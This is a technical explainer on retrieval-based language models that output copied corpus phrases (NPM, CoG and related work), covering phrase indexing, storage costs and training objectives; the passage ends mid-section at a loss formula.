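# Language models that write by copying retrieved phrases

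## From choosing a word to choosing a phrase

A language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting which words belong at a given place. Almost all language models build their output from a vocabulary, a fixed list of tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. A small family of designs instead searches a body of text, called the corpus, for a phrase that fits and copies it unchanged into the output. A phrase here is any unbroken run of tokens in the corpus, such as a single word or half a sentence.

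Three models make up the core of the family. Min, Shi and colleagues (2022) presented NPM, which fills gaps in sentences, in *Nonparametric Masked Language Modeling*. Lan, Cai and colleagues (2023) introduced CoG (Copy-Generator), which continues a given text, in *Copy Is All You Need*. In *Retrieval Is Accurate Generation*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) removed the preliminary document search that CoG relies on. Much of the interest in these models comes from the fact that a copied phrase can be traced to a specific place in a source document, unlike a phrase written by an ordinary model.

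### How an ordinary model picks a token

The text written so far is the prefix. An encoder, which is a neural network that turns text into vectors (lists of numbers), reads the prefix and condenses it into a single vector $h$. The model also holds one vector $v_w$ for each token $w$ in its vocabulary $V$. To see how well a token fits, the model takes the dot product of the two vectors: it multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. The softmax function then turns all these scores into probabilities:

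$$p(w \mid \text{prefix}) = \frac{\exp(v_w \cdot h)}{\sum_{w' \in V} \exp(v_{w'} \cdot h)}$$

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model picks the most likely token, or draws one at random according to these probabilities, then appends it to the prefix and repeats the process. A real model computes probabilities for tens of thousands of tokens at every step.

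Cao and colleagues describe this procedure as matching prefixes with tokens, and they point out that the two are encoded very differently. A deep network encodes the prefix, while each token's vector comes from a lookup table, so the vector for "cheap" is the same whether the writer means inexpensive or shoddy.

A masked language model fills a gap in a sentence instead of continuing a text. Its encoder reads the words on both sides of the gap, whereas a model that continues a text reads only the words on the left. NPM also fills gaps, so it can complete a sentence about the church of Hagios Demetrios with the name of the city, but it does not write the next paragraph. With an ordinary masked model, somebody has to know in advance how many tokens are missing, such as four for "Thessaloniki". NPM can fill the gap with a phrase of any length, so the token count isn't needed.

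### Trained weights and stored text

Asai, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval*, define a parametric language model as one that consults no outside data when it runs. Training fits the model's parameters $\theta$, also called weights, to a large collection of text. The trained model's output for an input $x$ is $y = f_\theta(x)$, so anything it writes about Thessaloniki, for example, has to come from $\theta$ or from what the user wrote.

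In a nonparametric model, the probabilities depend directly on a stored body of data, and the model becomes more complex as the data grow. Despite its name, such a model can have parameters, as Min and colleagues point out. NPM's encoder has 354 million, and CoG's two networks have 248 million in total. The nonparametric part is the set of possible outputs. Once the encoder has processed a page added to the corpus, the model can output the phrases on that page without any change to its weights.

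### Three uses of retrieved text

Retrieval, which means searching a store of text while the model is running, is now routine. Systems differ in where they use the retrieved text.

Retrieved text mostly enters through the prompt. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, call this family of methods the default way to give a model knowledge that its parameters lack. A search component finds passages, the system adds them to the prompt beside the question, and the model writes its answer token by token from its usual vocabulary. The passages shift the probabilities, but the model can ignore them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) object in *Nearest Neighbor Speculative Decoding for LLM Generation and Attribution* that text in the prompt only "softly biases" the output, and so does not reliably ensure faithful attribution.

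A second method leaves the prompt alone and changes the probabilities. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization Through Memorization*, built kNN-LM on the hunch that recognising similar prefixes is easier than predicting the next word. Any English speaker can tell that "Dickens wrote" and "Dickens is the author of" call for the same continuations, even without knowing a single title. So the system runs a trained model once over a text collection and stores a pair for every position: the vector $k_i$ of the words up to that point, and the token $w_i$ that came next. The result is a datastore. When the model later meets a prefix $x$ with vector $f(x)$, it looks up the set $\mathcal{N}$ of nearest stored vectors (1,024 of them in the experiments) and lets each one count for its own next token, the more heavily the closer it lies:

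$$p_{\text{kNN}}(w \mid x) \propto \sum_{(k_i, w_i) \in \mathcal{N},\; w_i = w} \exp\bigl(-\text{dist}(k_i, f(x))\bigr)$$

Then it averages this with the ordinary softmax probability:

$$p(w \mid x) = \lambda \, p_{\text{kNN}}(w \mid x) + (1 - \lambda) \, p_{\text{LM}}(w \mid x)$$

If the ordinary model gives a rare name a probability of 2 percent and the neighbours give it 60 percent, a $\lambda$ of 0.25 yields 16.5 percent. That value worked best on WikiText-103, a standard set of Wikipedia articles. For a model moved to an unfamiliar kind of text, 0.65 was better.

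The gains were large for a method that needs no extra training. On WikiText-103, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, fell from 18.65 to 16.12. A model trained on 100 million tokens, with a datastore of about 3 billion, reached 13.73, while a model trained on all 3 billion reached only 15.17. But kNN-LM still outputs one vocabulary token at a time, and each token's probability combines up to 1,024 neighbours with the ordinary model's prediction, so a word can't be traced to a single source passage.

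The remaining method is to output the retrieved phrase itself. CoG keeps the dot product and the exponential and swaps the list of candidates. In place of a vocabulary it has a phrase table, the stored vectors of all the phrases it may output, and the probability of phrase $k$ after a given prefix follows

$$p(k \mid \text{prefix}) \propto \exp(p_k \cdot q)$$

where $q$ is the prefix vector and $p_k$ the phrase vector, which an encoder computes from the phrase in its surroundings. Each occurrence of a phrase, meaning one appearance at one place in the corpus, therefore has a vector of its own. Lan and colleagues illustrate this with the prefix "The Dune film was released". CoG first copies a phrase with the date and country of the cinema release, then one about the warm reception. Next come three single tokens, "Before", "that" and a comma, and finally a long phrase about the festival premiere.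 That makes some thirty words in six steps.

The three single tokens do not come from the corpus. CoG also includes the vectors of an ordinary vocabulary in its phrase table, for cases where no phrase fits, and Cao and colleagues do the same. Both models are therefore hybrids, and when they output a vocabulary token, it has no source document. Li and colleagues' system, NEST, is a different kind of hybrid. It mixes probabilities as kNN-LM does, then copies a longer stretch from the corpus if the match looks good enough. Of these models, only NPM is fully nonparametric. It still reads text as tokens, but it has no vocabulary softmax, so it cannot output a word that is not in its corpus.

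Few researchers have continued to work on models that output phrases. Asai and colleagues gave NPM and CoG their own row in their 2024 overview of retrieval methods. In the 2026 survey, Tang and colleagues order the points at which evidence can enter a model, from the prompt down to the weights. They include a level for kNN-LM but none for models that output the phrase itself. Work still continues with *Flow of Spans* (Xue, Song and colleagues, 2026), which starts from CoG's design and trains the model on the many ways of cutting one sentence into phrases. This model is also a hybrid that uses a fixed vocabulary alongside the corpus phrases.

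### Where the idea came from

Output lists that change with the input are older than the transformer, the network design behind current language models. In *Pointer Networks*, Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly (2015) wanted a network for geometric puzzles such as finding the shortest tour through a set of cities. The answer consists of items from the input, so a fixed output list doesn't work when the number of cities varies. Their network already had an attention mechanism, which assigns a weight to every input item, and they used those weights as the probabilities of pointing to each item as the next output.

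Pointers became much less common after transformers arrived, but Godey and Artzi (2026) revived them in *Copy-Paste Language Models*. Their models, of up to 1.7 billion parameters, can point back to a token earlier in the context as well as choose one from the vocabulary. They reached the final training loss of otherwise identical models 1.25 to 2 times faster. This differs from copying retrieved phrases because the models copy only from their context and use no outside corpus.

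The idea of searching a whole corpus for a phrase came from question answering, where systems usually reread a document for each question. In *Phrase-Indexed Question Answering*, Seo, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2018) instead required the encoder to compute a vector for every candidate phrase before any question arrived. The answer was then the phrase whose vector best matched the question's. They stress that this system has to index a phrase by its context, whereas a search engine indexes a document by its content. For example, it is much easier to tell which questions "Thessaloniki" answers from the sentence around it than from the word alone.

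The restriction lowered accuracy at first. On a standard reading test, their best system scored 62.7 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the right answer, while unrestricted systems scored 89.3. *Real-Time Open-Domain Question Answering with Dense-Sparse Phrase Index* (2019) applied the method to much larger collections. Lee, Sung and colleagues then closed most of the gap in *Learning Dense Representations of Phrases at Scale* (2020) with DensePhrases, which searches some 60 billion phrases from English Wikipedia. It correctly answered 40.9 percent of the questions in the Natural Questions test, compared with 41.5 percent for a strong system that reads retrieved passages.

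In principle, a system that answers questions by retrieving phrases can become a writing model if the question is replaced with the text so far and the retrieval is repeated. NPM uses DensePhrases' method of representing a phrase by its first and last token, and Cao and colleagues start their phrase encoder from DensePhrases' trained weights. However, an unfinished sentence can continue in many acceptable ways, whereas a question usually has one right answer.

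### Why replace the vocabulary

One motive is dissatisfaction with the softmax. The true next-token probabilities can be laid out in a table with a row for every possible prefix and a column for every token, where each entry is the logarithm of a probability. A model has to reproduce this table by multiplying two thinner ones, the prefix vectors and the token vectors. A table's rank is the number of independent rows from which one can build all the others by scaling and adding, and the rank of this product is at most $d$, the length of the vectors. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) showed that if the true table's rank exceeds $d$ by more than one, the model must get the probabilities wrong for at least one prefix. At the time, $d$ was typically in the hundreds, and vocabularies ran to about 100,000 tokens.

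Yang and colleagues admit that real language's need for so high a rank is a hypothesis, since nobody has the true table. They argue that the next word often depends on context, giving the example that "korea" is likely to follow "north" in an article on world politics but unlikely to in a textbook on American domestic history.

The bottleneck now seems to do its most serious damage during training. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove that vectors of only two numbers can give the most likely token its correct probability to any desired precision. But in training, the gradient, which sets the direction in which each weight moves, has to pass back from the whole vocabulary through the $d$ numbers of the prefix vector. Godey and Artzi find that in models such as GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, 95 to 99 percent of the gradient's size is lost on the way.

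A phrase table is at best a partial fix. The prefix and phrase are still compared by a dot product of short vectors, and Godey and Artzi's derivation covers any output layer that works from a single prefix vector. However, a word now has a separate vector for each occurrence, so the vectors for "cheap" in a delighted headset review and "cheap" in a complaint can be far apart. NPM adds up the contributions of all these vectors, and the rank limit does not apply to the logarithm of such a sum. The remedy that Yang and colleagues proposed, an average of several softmaxes, works for the same reason.

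A more practical motive is to handle rare words better. An ordinary model must build "Thessaloniki" from four tokens, and Min and colleagues argue that a softmax over a finite vocabulary can bias models against predicting such words. NPM treats the name as one phrase and can retrieve it even if it occurs only once in the corpus. kNN-LM offers some independent support. When Khandelwal and colleagues examined by hand the cases where retrieved neighbours helped most, they found names, facts and near-duplicate sentences.

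The other motive is traceable output. Lee and colleagues had already noted that a system that extracts its answer "directly locates the source of the answer, which is more interpretable". Cao and colleagues make interpretability a stated aim, because each retrieved phrase can be traced to its original document. Lan and colleagues treat the link to the document as partly a legal matter and recommend quoting the source openly when a copied phrase is long.

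"Interpretable" may suggest more in these passages than a link to the source can show. A reader who follows the link learns where the words appear, but not why the model chose that occurrence out of millions. That choice depends on an encoder with hundreds of millions of weights. Does the source faithfully explain what produced the output, or does it only give the correct location of the words? And what does a model give up in capability, speed and storage to provide that location?

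## Storing a corpus as phrase vectors

Before a model can copy a phrase, it needs a vector for that phrase. A neural network processes the corpus once, passage by passage, and the system saves the vectors it produces. A short passage contains thousands of phrases, so storing a separate vector for each phrase in Wikipedia alone would take hundreds of terabytes.

### The same words in two places

The encoder reads a whole passage and returns one vector for each token. Each vector includes information from the other tokens in the passage, so the vector for "torch" depends on the sentence around it. The passages are short. CoG's phrase encoder reads at most 256 tokens at a time, and Cao and colleagues cut Wikipedia into blocks of up to 128 words. If a block mentions only "the film" and the title appears in the block before, the title has no effect on the vectors for that phrase.

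This is why each occurrence of a phrase has its own entry. Min and colleagues illustrate the effect of context with three sentences in which "torch" refers to an infection in pregnancy, an object that a passenger wants to take on board, and a software library. In RoBERTa, the ordinary masked model that supplies NPM's starting weights, the similarity scores between the three uses of "torch" range from 29.4 to 30.4. All the other scores listed for RoBERTa also fall between 29 and 31, so the model hardly separates the meanings. In a variant of NPM that outputs single tokens, the three uses score only 12.3 to 16.2, well below pairs of words that share a meaning. Because the sentences are hand-picked, they illustrate the aim of the training, which the next section covers, better than they measure its success.

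### A start vector and an end vector

A passage of $n$ tokens contains $n$ phrases of one token, $n-1$ of two tokens, and so on down to a single phrase that spans the whole passage, for a total of $n(n+1)/2$. A passage of 256 tokens contains 32,896 phrases.

NPM and CoG avoid storing them all by building each phrase vector from its two ends, as Lee and colleagues did in DensePhrases. The vector of the phrase from position $i$ to position $j$ is

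$$p_{i:j} = [s_i \, ; \, e_j]$$

where $s_i$ is the start vector of the first token, $e_j$ is the end vector of the last token, and the semicolon means that one list of numbers follows the other. If the query vector also consists of two halves, $q = [q^s \, ; \, q^e]$, the dot product splits into a sum:

$$p_{i:j} \cdot q = s_i \cdot q^s + e_j \cdot q^e$$

The system now needs only 256 start scores and 256 end scores to calculate the score of any of the 32,896 phrases. Suppose "Saint" scores 3 as a start and 1 as an end, while "Demetrius" scores 0.5 as a start and 4 as an end. Then "Saint" alone gets 4, "Demetrius" alone gets 4.5, and "Saint Demetrius" gets 7.

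*Real-Time Open-Domain Question Answering with Dense-Sparse Phrase Index* estimates the storage its system, DenSPI, needs for English Wikipedia, which by its count has about 3 billion tokens and therefore about 60 billion phrases of up to 20 words. At 961 numbers per phrase and 4 bytes per number, storing a separate vector for each phrase would take 240 TB. Sharing the start and end vectors among phrases reduces this to 12 TB.

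The sum does not reflect whether a start and an end belong together, which is a weakness. The DenSPI paper describes a text that introduces Barack Obama as the "44th President of the US" and says in the next sentence that he had also been a lawyer. Either job is a good answer to what Obama did for a living, so "44th" is a strong start and "lawyer" is a strong end, and the system may return everything from "44th" to "lawyer". To prevent this, DenSPI adds a "coherency" number for each pair of positions. Without it, the share of exactly right answers on SQuAD, a reading test, fell from 73.6 to 71.5 percent. Lee and colleagues dropped the number, and neither NPM nor CoG has one.

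A phrase's entry contains vectors only for its two ends, so it reflects the words in between only as far as the encoder has included information about them in those vectors. For this reason, Lee and colleagues chose SpanBERT, whose training includes predicting the inside of a phrase from its endpoints. Replacing plain BERT with SpanBERT raised their SQuAD accuracy from 71.9 to 73.2 percent.

### Three choices of encoder

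NPM encodes both the corpus and the sentence with the gap using one network, RoBERTa large. It replaces the gap with two special markers, one for the start of the missing phrase and one for its end. The vectors at those positions are $q^s$ and $q^e$. Each corpus token has a single vector, which serves as a start vector when the token begins a phrase and as an end vector when it ends one.

CoG encodes the prefix with GPT-2, which reads from left to right and can extend its earlier computation as the text grows. It encodes the corpus with BERT, which can read in both directions because the corpus is already complete. Both networks produce vectors of 768 numbers. Two small additional networks turn each BERT vector into a start vector and an end vector of 384 numbers each. A start vector joined to an end vector is as long as GPT-2's prefix vector, so CoG in effect matches the first half of the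 prefix vector against phrase starts and the second half against phrase ends.

Cao and colleagues also use GPT-2 to encode the prefix, but take the phrase encoder from DensePhrases. They join the vectors of a phrase's first and last tokens and project the result to the length of the prefix vector. Their table holds one entry per phrase instead of one per token, which is feasible because they include so few phrases.

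| | NPM | CoG | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder for the text to be completed | RoBERTa large | GPT-2 | GPT-2 |
| Encoder for the corpus | the same RoBERTa large | BERT | DensePhrases |
| Entries from the corpus | one vector per token | a start and an end vector per token | one vector per selected phrase |
| Fixed vocabulary as well | no | yes | yes |

Stored vectors only work with the encoder that produced them, so if its weights change, the system has to encode the whole corpus again. For DenSPI, encoding Wikipedia took 500 GPU-hours, and Lee and colleagues also report hundreds of GPU-hours. Cao and colleagues avoid re-encoding by keeping the phrase encoder fixed and training only the prefix encoder.

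### The storage bill

Min and colleagues report that NPM needs 70 GB of memory and 1.4 TB of disk for its largest corpus, the English Wikipedia. Their 2019 copy has 810 million tokens, so each token takes about 1,730 bytes of disk. At roughly four characters per token, the vectors take up about 400 times as much space as the text.

The length of the vectors explains most of this. RoBERTa large produces 1,024 numbers per token. At 2 bytes per number, that is 2,048 bytes per token and 1.66 TB for the corpus; at 4 bytes, it would be 3.3 TB. The reported 1.4 TB is close to the 2-byte figure, though somewhat lower. RetoMaton, a relative of kNN-LM, needs a similar amount of storage per token. Its datastore for WikiText-103 takes 200 GB with 2-byte numbers, according to documentation reproduced on Ecosyste.ms. WikiText-103 has just over 100 million tokens, so each takes a little under 2,000 bytes.

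The 70 GB of memory comes to only 86 bytes per token, far too little for the full vectors, so most of the data has to stay on disk.

Comparisons by parameter count leave out the stored corpus. NPM has about one five-hundredth of the parameters of GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that Min and colleagues compare it with. But GPT-3's weights would fill about 350 GB at 2 bytes each, a quarter of the disk space that NPM's corpus needs. NPM does save GPU memory, which is much more expensive than disk space.

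The storage needed grows in proportion to the corpus. At NPM's rate, a trillion tokens would need about 1,700 TB of disk and 86 TB of memory. CoG's vectors are shorter, but storing 768 two-byte numbers per token would still take 1,500 TB. Cao and colleagues expect computational problems with corpora larger than Wikipedia and suggest clustering, shorter vectors and faster search as possible remedies.

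### Fewer bytes per vector

The simplest way to compress the vectors is to store each number less precisely. DenSPI uses one byte per number instead of four, and DensePhrases uses half a byte. DensePhrases also filters out about three quarters of the tokens, and the two steps together bring its index for all of Wikipedia to 320 GB.

Product quantization saves more space. It cuts each vector into short pieces and replaces each piece with the number of its closest match in a small catalogue of typical pieces. With 64 pieces and one byte for each catalogue number, a vector of 1,024 numbers shrinks from 2,048 bytes to 64. The stored vector is only an approximation, so a different phrase may rank first.

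How much accuracy the system loses when the vectors are compressed depends on whether the rest of it adapts. DenSPI's developers found no setting of product quantization that avoided a significant drop. Two years later, *Phrase Retrieval Learns Passage Retrieval, Too* (2021) reduced the DensePhrases index from 307 GB to 69 GB with an improved version of the method. Accuracy in finding the right passage was poor until further training adjusted the query encoder to the compressed vectors.

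Min and colleagues point to *A Memory Efficient Baseline for Open Domain Question Answering* (2020) as one example of how to save space. It shrank a question-answering system from 79 GB to 2.1 GB, but accuracy on the Natural Questions test fell from 50.4 to 44.0 percent. A larger version went from 81 GB to 5.1 GB and lost only 1.1 points. But that system stores one vector per passage, so its index is far smaller than a phrase table even before compression.

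The table below converts the figures for phrase indexes to bytes per token. This is fairer than comparing total index sizes for "Wikipedia", because DenSPI's version has 3 billion tokens, nearly four times NPM's 810 million. The DensePhrases rows also assume 3 billion tokens.

| Index | Total | Bytes per corpus token | At a trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenSPI, separate vector for every phrase | 240 TB | 80,000 | 80,000 TB |
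| DenSPI, shared start and end vectors | 12 TB | 4,000 | 4,000 TB |
| NPM, on disk | 1.4 TB | 1,730 | 1,730 TB |
| DenSPI, filtered, one byte per number | 1.2 TB | 400 | 400 TB |
| DensePhrases | 320 GB | 107 | 107 TB |
| DensePhrases with product quantization | 69 GB | 23 | 23 TB |

So a trillion-token table need not take up petabytes. But the smallest storage figures come from question answering, where the system retrieves once per question. A writing model retrieves repeatedly, and a badly chosen phrase becomes part of the prefix for every later choice. Accuracy on questions is therefore weak evidence that a writing model would work well with the same compression.

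Newer methods save space mainly by storing less detail about each document. *Semiparametric Retrieval via Binary Bag-of-Tokens Index* (2025) reduces an index from 31 GB to 2 GB and builds it in one CPU-hour instead of 30 GPU-hours. But the index finds chunks of text and has no vectors for the phrases inside them, so it could replace CoG's initial document search but not its phrase table.

*H+ Embedding* (2026) does store phrase vectors that depend on context, and it caps the number per document. With a cap of 16, for example, a 256-token passage would need a sixteenth of the vectors that NPM stores for it. But the method uses these phrases to rank documents and never outputs them. In a copying model, the cap would also limit the number of phrases available to copy. Neither method has yet reduced the storage needed to keep every phrase in a large corpus ready for copying.

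### Fewer phrases in the table

The alternative is to leave out some phrases, most obviously the common ones, because every occurrence takes up an entry and a stock expression such as "as well as" can have millions. Cao and colleagues found that dropping the most frequent 1 percent of phrases in Wikipedia halved the number of entries.

Their full set of rules is much stricter. A program first analyses the grammar of each sentence, and only complete grammatical units of 2 to 10 words qualify. The rules then exclude many types of unit, including prepositional phrases and whole clauses, as well as phrases that are too common or too rare. This leaves 137,101,097 phrases from 29,488,431 blocks, or fewer than five per block, although a full block of 128 words contains about 1,100 runs of 2 to 10 words. By the same arithmetic as before, the table would take around 210 GB at 2 bytes per number.

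The frequency limits use inverse document frequency, the logarithm of the ratio of all documents to those containing the phrase. For two-word phrases, this value must lie between 10.50 and 14.08. If the logarithm is natural and the documents are the 29.5 million blocks, a two-word phrase must appear in at least 23 blocks and at most about 810. A two-word name that appears in only ten blocks would then be left out, which weakens one of the main arguments for copying, that it helps with rare names.

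"Thessaloniki" shows the problem without any assumption about logarithms. Because it is a single word, it can't enter this table by itself however often it occurs, and the model has to assemble it from vocabulary tokens unless it copies a longer phrase that contains it. None of the three phrases that CoG copies in the Dune example would qualify either, because one begins with a preposition, another begins with "and", and the last is a whole clause of more than ten words.

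DenSPI and DensePhrases prune differently, using a small classifier to estimate how likely each token is to begin or end an answer and discarding the unlikely ones. *Bridging the Training-Inference Gap for Dense Phrase Retrieval* (2022) found that this can even improve accuracy, because it also removes wrong answers. That benefit may not carry over to writing, because many continuations begin with words such as "and" or "was", which rarely begin an answer.

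Cao and colleagues can restore filtered phrases without retraining, and they also tested a table three times as large. While a phrase is missing, a hybrid model can write the same words only from its vocabulary, without a source. If every occurrence of a word were pruned, NPM could not output that word.

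## Training a model to pick phrases

An ordinary language model needs no labelled data, because the right answer at each position is the next token in the training text. Training lowers a number called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. A probability of 0.67 gives a loss of 0.40, and a probability of 0.09 gives a loss of 2.41.

The text alone does not determine which phrases a model should output. Cao and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "Flag burning sends a powerful message". A model could write it word by word from a vocabulary. It could also copy "Flag burning" from a page that defines the term, add "sends" from the vocabulary, and copy "a powerful message" from a text about songs. Any of the five gaps between the six words can be a phrase boundary, so the sentence can be divided in 32 ways. A phrase may also occur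 in thousands of places. The example includes two sources for "a powerful message", neither related to flags. In one, each song has such a message, and in the other, a song sends it through its lyrics.

Before training can begin, the model's designers have to define which cuts and which occurrences count as correct. Researchers in machine translation had already faced the problem of cuts. *Beyond Word-based Language Model in Statistical Machine Translation* (2015) points out that no unique way of cutting a sentence into phrases is available in advance, and proposes a smallest permitted unit, the "minimal phrase", to get around this. *Phrase Based Language Model For Statistical Machine Translation* (2015) treats the cut as a hidden variable and describes both adding up the probabilities of all possible cuts and keeping only the most probable one. Designers of copying models have the same choice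 between adding up and selecting, for occurrences as well as for cuts.

### NPM: every recurrence counts

NPM learns by filling gaps, so the program that makes the gaps also determines where each phrase begins and ends. The program processes one batch of 512 text sequences at a time, each up to 256 tokens long. In each sequence, it finds runs of tokens that also occur in another sequence in the batch, and hides some of them.

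Min and colleagues give the example of a passage about the 2010 American football season. The program hides "2010", "the Seattle Seahawks" and "to the" because another passage about the same team contains all three. It replaces each hidden phrase, whatever its length, with the two markers described earlier, whose vectors are $q^s$ and $q^e$. The encoder reads the passage with these markers in place, and also reads every passage in its original form to produce the token vectors that the model could retrieve.

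The loss then compares $q^s$ with the tokens of all the other sequences in the batch. The positives, $S^+$, are the tokens where a copy of the hidden phrase begins. The negatives, $S^-$, are all the rest. For the start of the phrase, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{start}} = -\log \frac{\sum_{y \in S^+} \exp(\text{sim}(q^s, y))}{\sum_{y \in S^+ \cup S^-} \exp(\text{sim}(q^s, y))}$$

where sim is the dot product divided by the square root of the vector length, which is 32 for NPM. An identical term compares $q^e$ with the tokens where copies of the phrase end, and the total is the sum of the two. Losses of this type are called contrastive, because they raise the scores of some candidates relative to others instead of aiming for a fixed value.

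NPM's loss rewards finding the right string, whichever occurrence supplies it, because the numerator sums over all the string's occurrences. Suppose "the Seattle Seahawks" recurs twice, with exponentials of 8 and 1, and the exponentials of all the negatives add up to 3. The fraction is 9/12, and the loss is 0.29. The loss would be the same if the two occurrences had 4.5 each. But differentiating the loss shows that the occurrence with 8 gets eight times the upward push of the other, so training mostly strengthens whichever match is already closest.

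This lets the encoder favour occurrences in a fitting context, but the loss doesn't require it. The hidden "to the" comes from a sentence in which the Seahawks lost to the Bears. Its match is in a similar sentence, about losing a Super Bowl to the New England Patriots, but "to the" in a recipe would count just as much. Training can also push a phrase away from a gap it would fit. The second passage also calls the team "the Seahawks", which would fit the gap, but that is a different string, so both of its tokens are negatives.

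Min and colleagues make meaningless matches less likely by filling each batch with sequences from the same document where possible. A repeated phrase is then more likely to have a similar context, and the negatives are harder to tell from the right answer because they come from closely related text. Earlier work collected related passages with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. Min and colleagues thought this would take too much computation for billions of tokens. Grouping by document probably also helps separate the senses of "torch", since few documents use the word for both an infection and a software library.

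The program hides 15 percent of the tokens and draws the length of each hidden phrase from a geometric distribution. Half the draws give one token, a quarter give two and an eighth give three, so most training phrases are very short. The program also stops hiding a phrase that it has already hidden more than ten times in the batch, which prevents strings like "to the" from dominating the training phrases.

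During training, the model picks the answer for each gap from the roughly 131,000 tokens in the batch, which stands in for the full corpus. NPM's copy of Wikipedia has 810 million tokens. Searching the full corpus at every step would be far too slow, and encoding it again after each change to the weights would be even slower. The 100,000 training steps cover about 13 billion tokens of Wikipedia and news, roughly one pass through the collection.

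### CoG: the longest match

A model that writes whole texts has no gaps to mark where phrases start and end. Lan and colleagues choose each phrase's boundaries and the occurrence to copy before training, using a greedy procedure called forward maximum matching. A program reads each training document from left to right. At each position, it looks for the longest run of tokens that also occurs in another document. If the run is longer than two tokens, it becomes a phrase, and the program records where it found the copy. Otherwise, the program takes only the next token and labels it as coming from the vocabulary.

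Comparing every document with millions of others would take too long, so the program searches only the 1,024 documents most similar to the one it is cutting into phrases. DPR, a neural search system for passages, selects them.

The procedure cuts the flag sentence differently from the way described above. Suppose each word is one token and the similar documents include the definition of flag burning and the text about the song that sends a powerful message. "Flag burning" matches the definition but is only two tokens long, so "Flag" and "burning" both become vocabulary tokens. The longest match starting at "sends" is "sends a powerful message", and the song text becomes the source of that phrase.

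With the targets fixed, the loss for the phrase at step $k$ is

$$-\log \frac{e^{\,q_k \cdot p_k}}{Z_k}, \qquad Z_k = \sum_{r \in \mathcal{P}_k} e^{\,q_k \cdot r} + \sum_{w \in V} e^{\,q_k \cdot v_w}$$

and the phrase loss $\mathcal{L}_p$ is its average over all the phrases in the document. Here $q_k$ is the vector of the prefix before phrase $k$, and $p_k$ is the vector of the occurrence that the program recorded. The set $\mathcal{P}_k$ contains all the phrases in that occurrence's document, and $V$ is the vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Where the program took a single token, the token's own vector replaces $p_k$.

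The numerator now has only one term, so CoG's loss rewards only one occurrence of one phrase. Every other candidate in the denominator counts as wrong, including those that would lead to the same text. In the flag example, these are "sends", "sends a" and "sends a powerful" from the song text, and the vocabulary token "sends". Penalising the shorter versions teaches CoG to end phrases as late as possible. If the song text contained the phrase twice, the formula would also count the second copy as wrong.

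Nearly all the phrases that compete with the right one come from the document that contains it, though the paper's appendix describes a somewhat wider pool, the phrases in a batch of documents. The loss therefore trains CoG to choose well within a document that DPR has already found. DPR finds documents both when the program prepares the training data and when the finished model writes. Cao and colleagues object that this makes CoG highly dependent on an external search tool, and that the procedure cannot guarantee the best phrase overall.

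To train the vocabulary tokens as well, Lan and colleagues add an ordinary next-token loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_p + \mathcal{L}_t$$

The model can satisfy both the phrase loss and the token loss, even when they push a token's score in opposite directions. After "Flag burning", the phrase loss lowers the score of the vocabulary token "sends", and the token loss raises it. Because the token loss compares tokens only with each other, the model can satisfy both by scoring the long phrase above every token and "sends" above the other tokens.

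Longest matches are chosen without regard to grammar, so a run can end in the middle of a unit of meaning. Lan and colleagues report a similar problem in CoG's output, where the model copied "Rhine and Main" from a passage about the "Rhine and Main river valleys" and then wrote about the rivers rather than the valleys. One example can't show that the way the training text was cut caused the error, but nothing about those cuts would have discouraged it.

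A later experiment gives better reason to doubt that the longest match is the best training target. In *Generation with Dynamic Vocabulary*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2024) trained some variants of a related model on greedy matches and others on random runs of two to five words. They measured the output with MAUVE, a score of up to 100 for how closely the distribution of generated text matches that of human text. The five variants trained on random runs scored 24.0 to 25.7, and the six trained on greedy matches scored 21.3 to 22.9. Building the phrase table for greedy matching also took about 15 hours, while the random runs needed no preparation. Liu and colleagues suggest that a random run may be a stronger training target because its link to the context is more complex.

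The comparison covers only phrase boundaries. Liu and colleagues' encoder computes a phrase's vector from its words alone, so every occurrence of a phrase has the same vector and the model doesn't choose between sources. The greedy matches also gave lower perplexity. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that the longest available copy is the natural target for a model learning to write.

### Targets that the model can replace

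Cao and colleagues make the initial choice more carefully and then let the model revise it. Each training example consists of a prefix, the phrase that should follow it, and an occurrence of that phrase in a supporting document. The training text comes from MiniPile, a mixed collection, and the supporting documents come from Wikipedia.

The grammar and frequency rules described in the previous section limit which phrases qualify. "A powerful message" can qualify because it is a grammatical unit, but "burning sends" cannot. The rules also leave out common phrases, which Cao and colleagues argue often carry little specific meaning and could unbalance the training.

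To pick an occurrence, the program groups identical phrases and uses BM25 to find ten candidates for each one. The DensePhrases encoder then scores how close each candidate is in meaning to the phrase in the training text, which is meant to keep different senses of the same words apart. All the preparation, including the grammatical analysis, takes about 24 hours on eight GPUs.

Cao and colleagues expect these targets to be noisy, so they add iterative self-reinforcement. For each prefix, the partly trained model retrieves the 128 best phrases from the entire phrase table. The program discards any that do not match the text that follows the prefix. Of those left, the one with the highest matching score becomes the new target. If none are left, the old target stays.

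In the paper's example, the prefix "Go right for the top when you" continues with "want to make things happen". The initial target might be "want". Suppose the model retrieves "want", "want to", "want to make things happen", "need" and "can". The last two are discarded because they don't match the text. If the model scores "want to make things happen" highest of the remaining three, that phrase replaces "want" as the target. The example is simplified, since the rules for the phrase table would normally exclude "want to".

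This method resembles keeping only the most probable cut, except that the model chooses the occurrence at the same time and repeats the choice as it improves. Unlike CoG, the method has no built-in preference for length, so a long phrase becomes the target only if the model already ranks it above the shorter ones.

The loss has the same general form as CoG's:

$$\mathcal{L}_p = -\log \frac{\exp(q \cdot p_s)}{\exp(q \cdot p_s) + \sum_{t \in \mathcal{N}} \exp(q \cdot p_t)}$$

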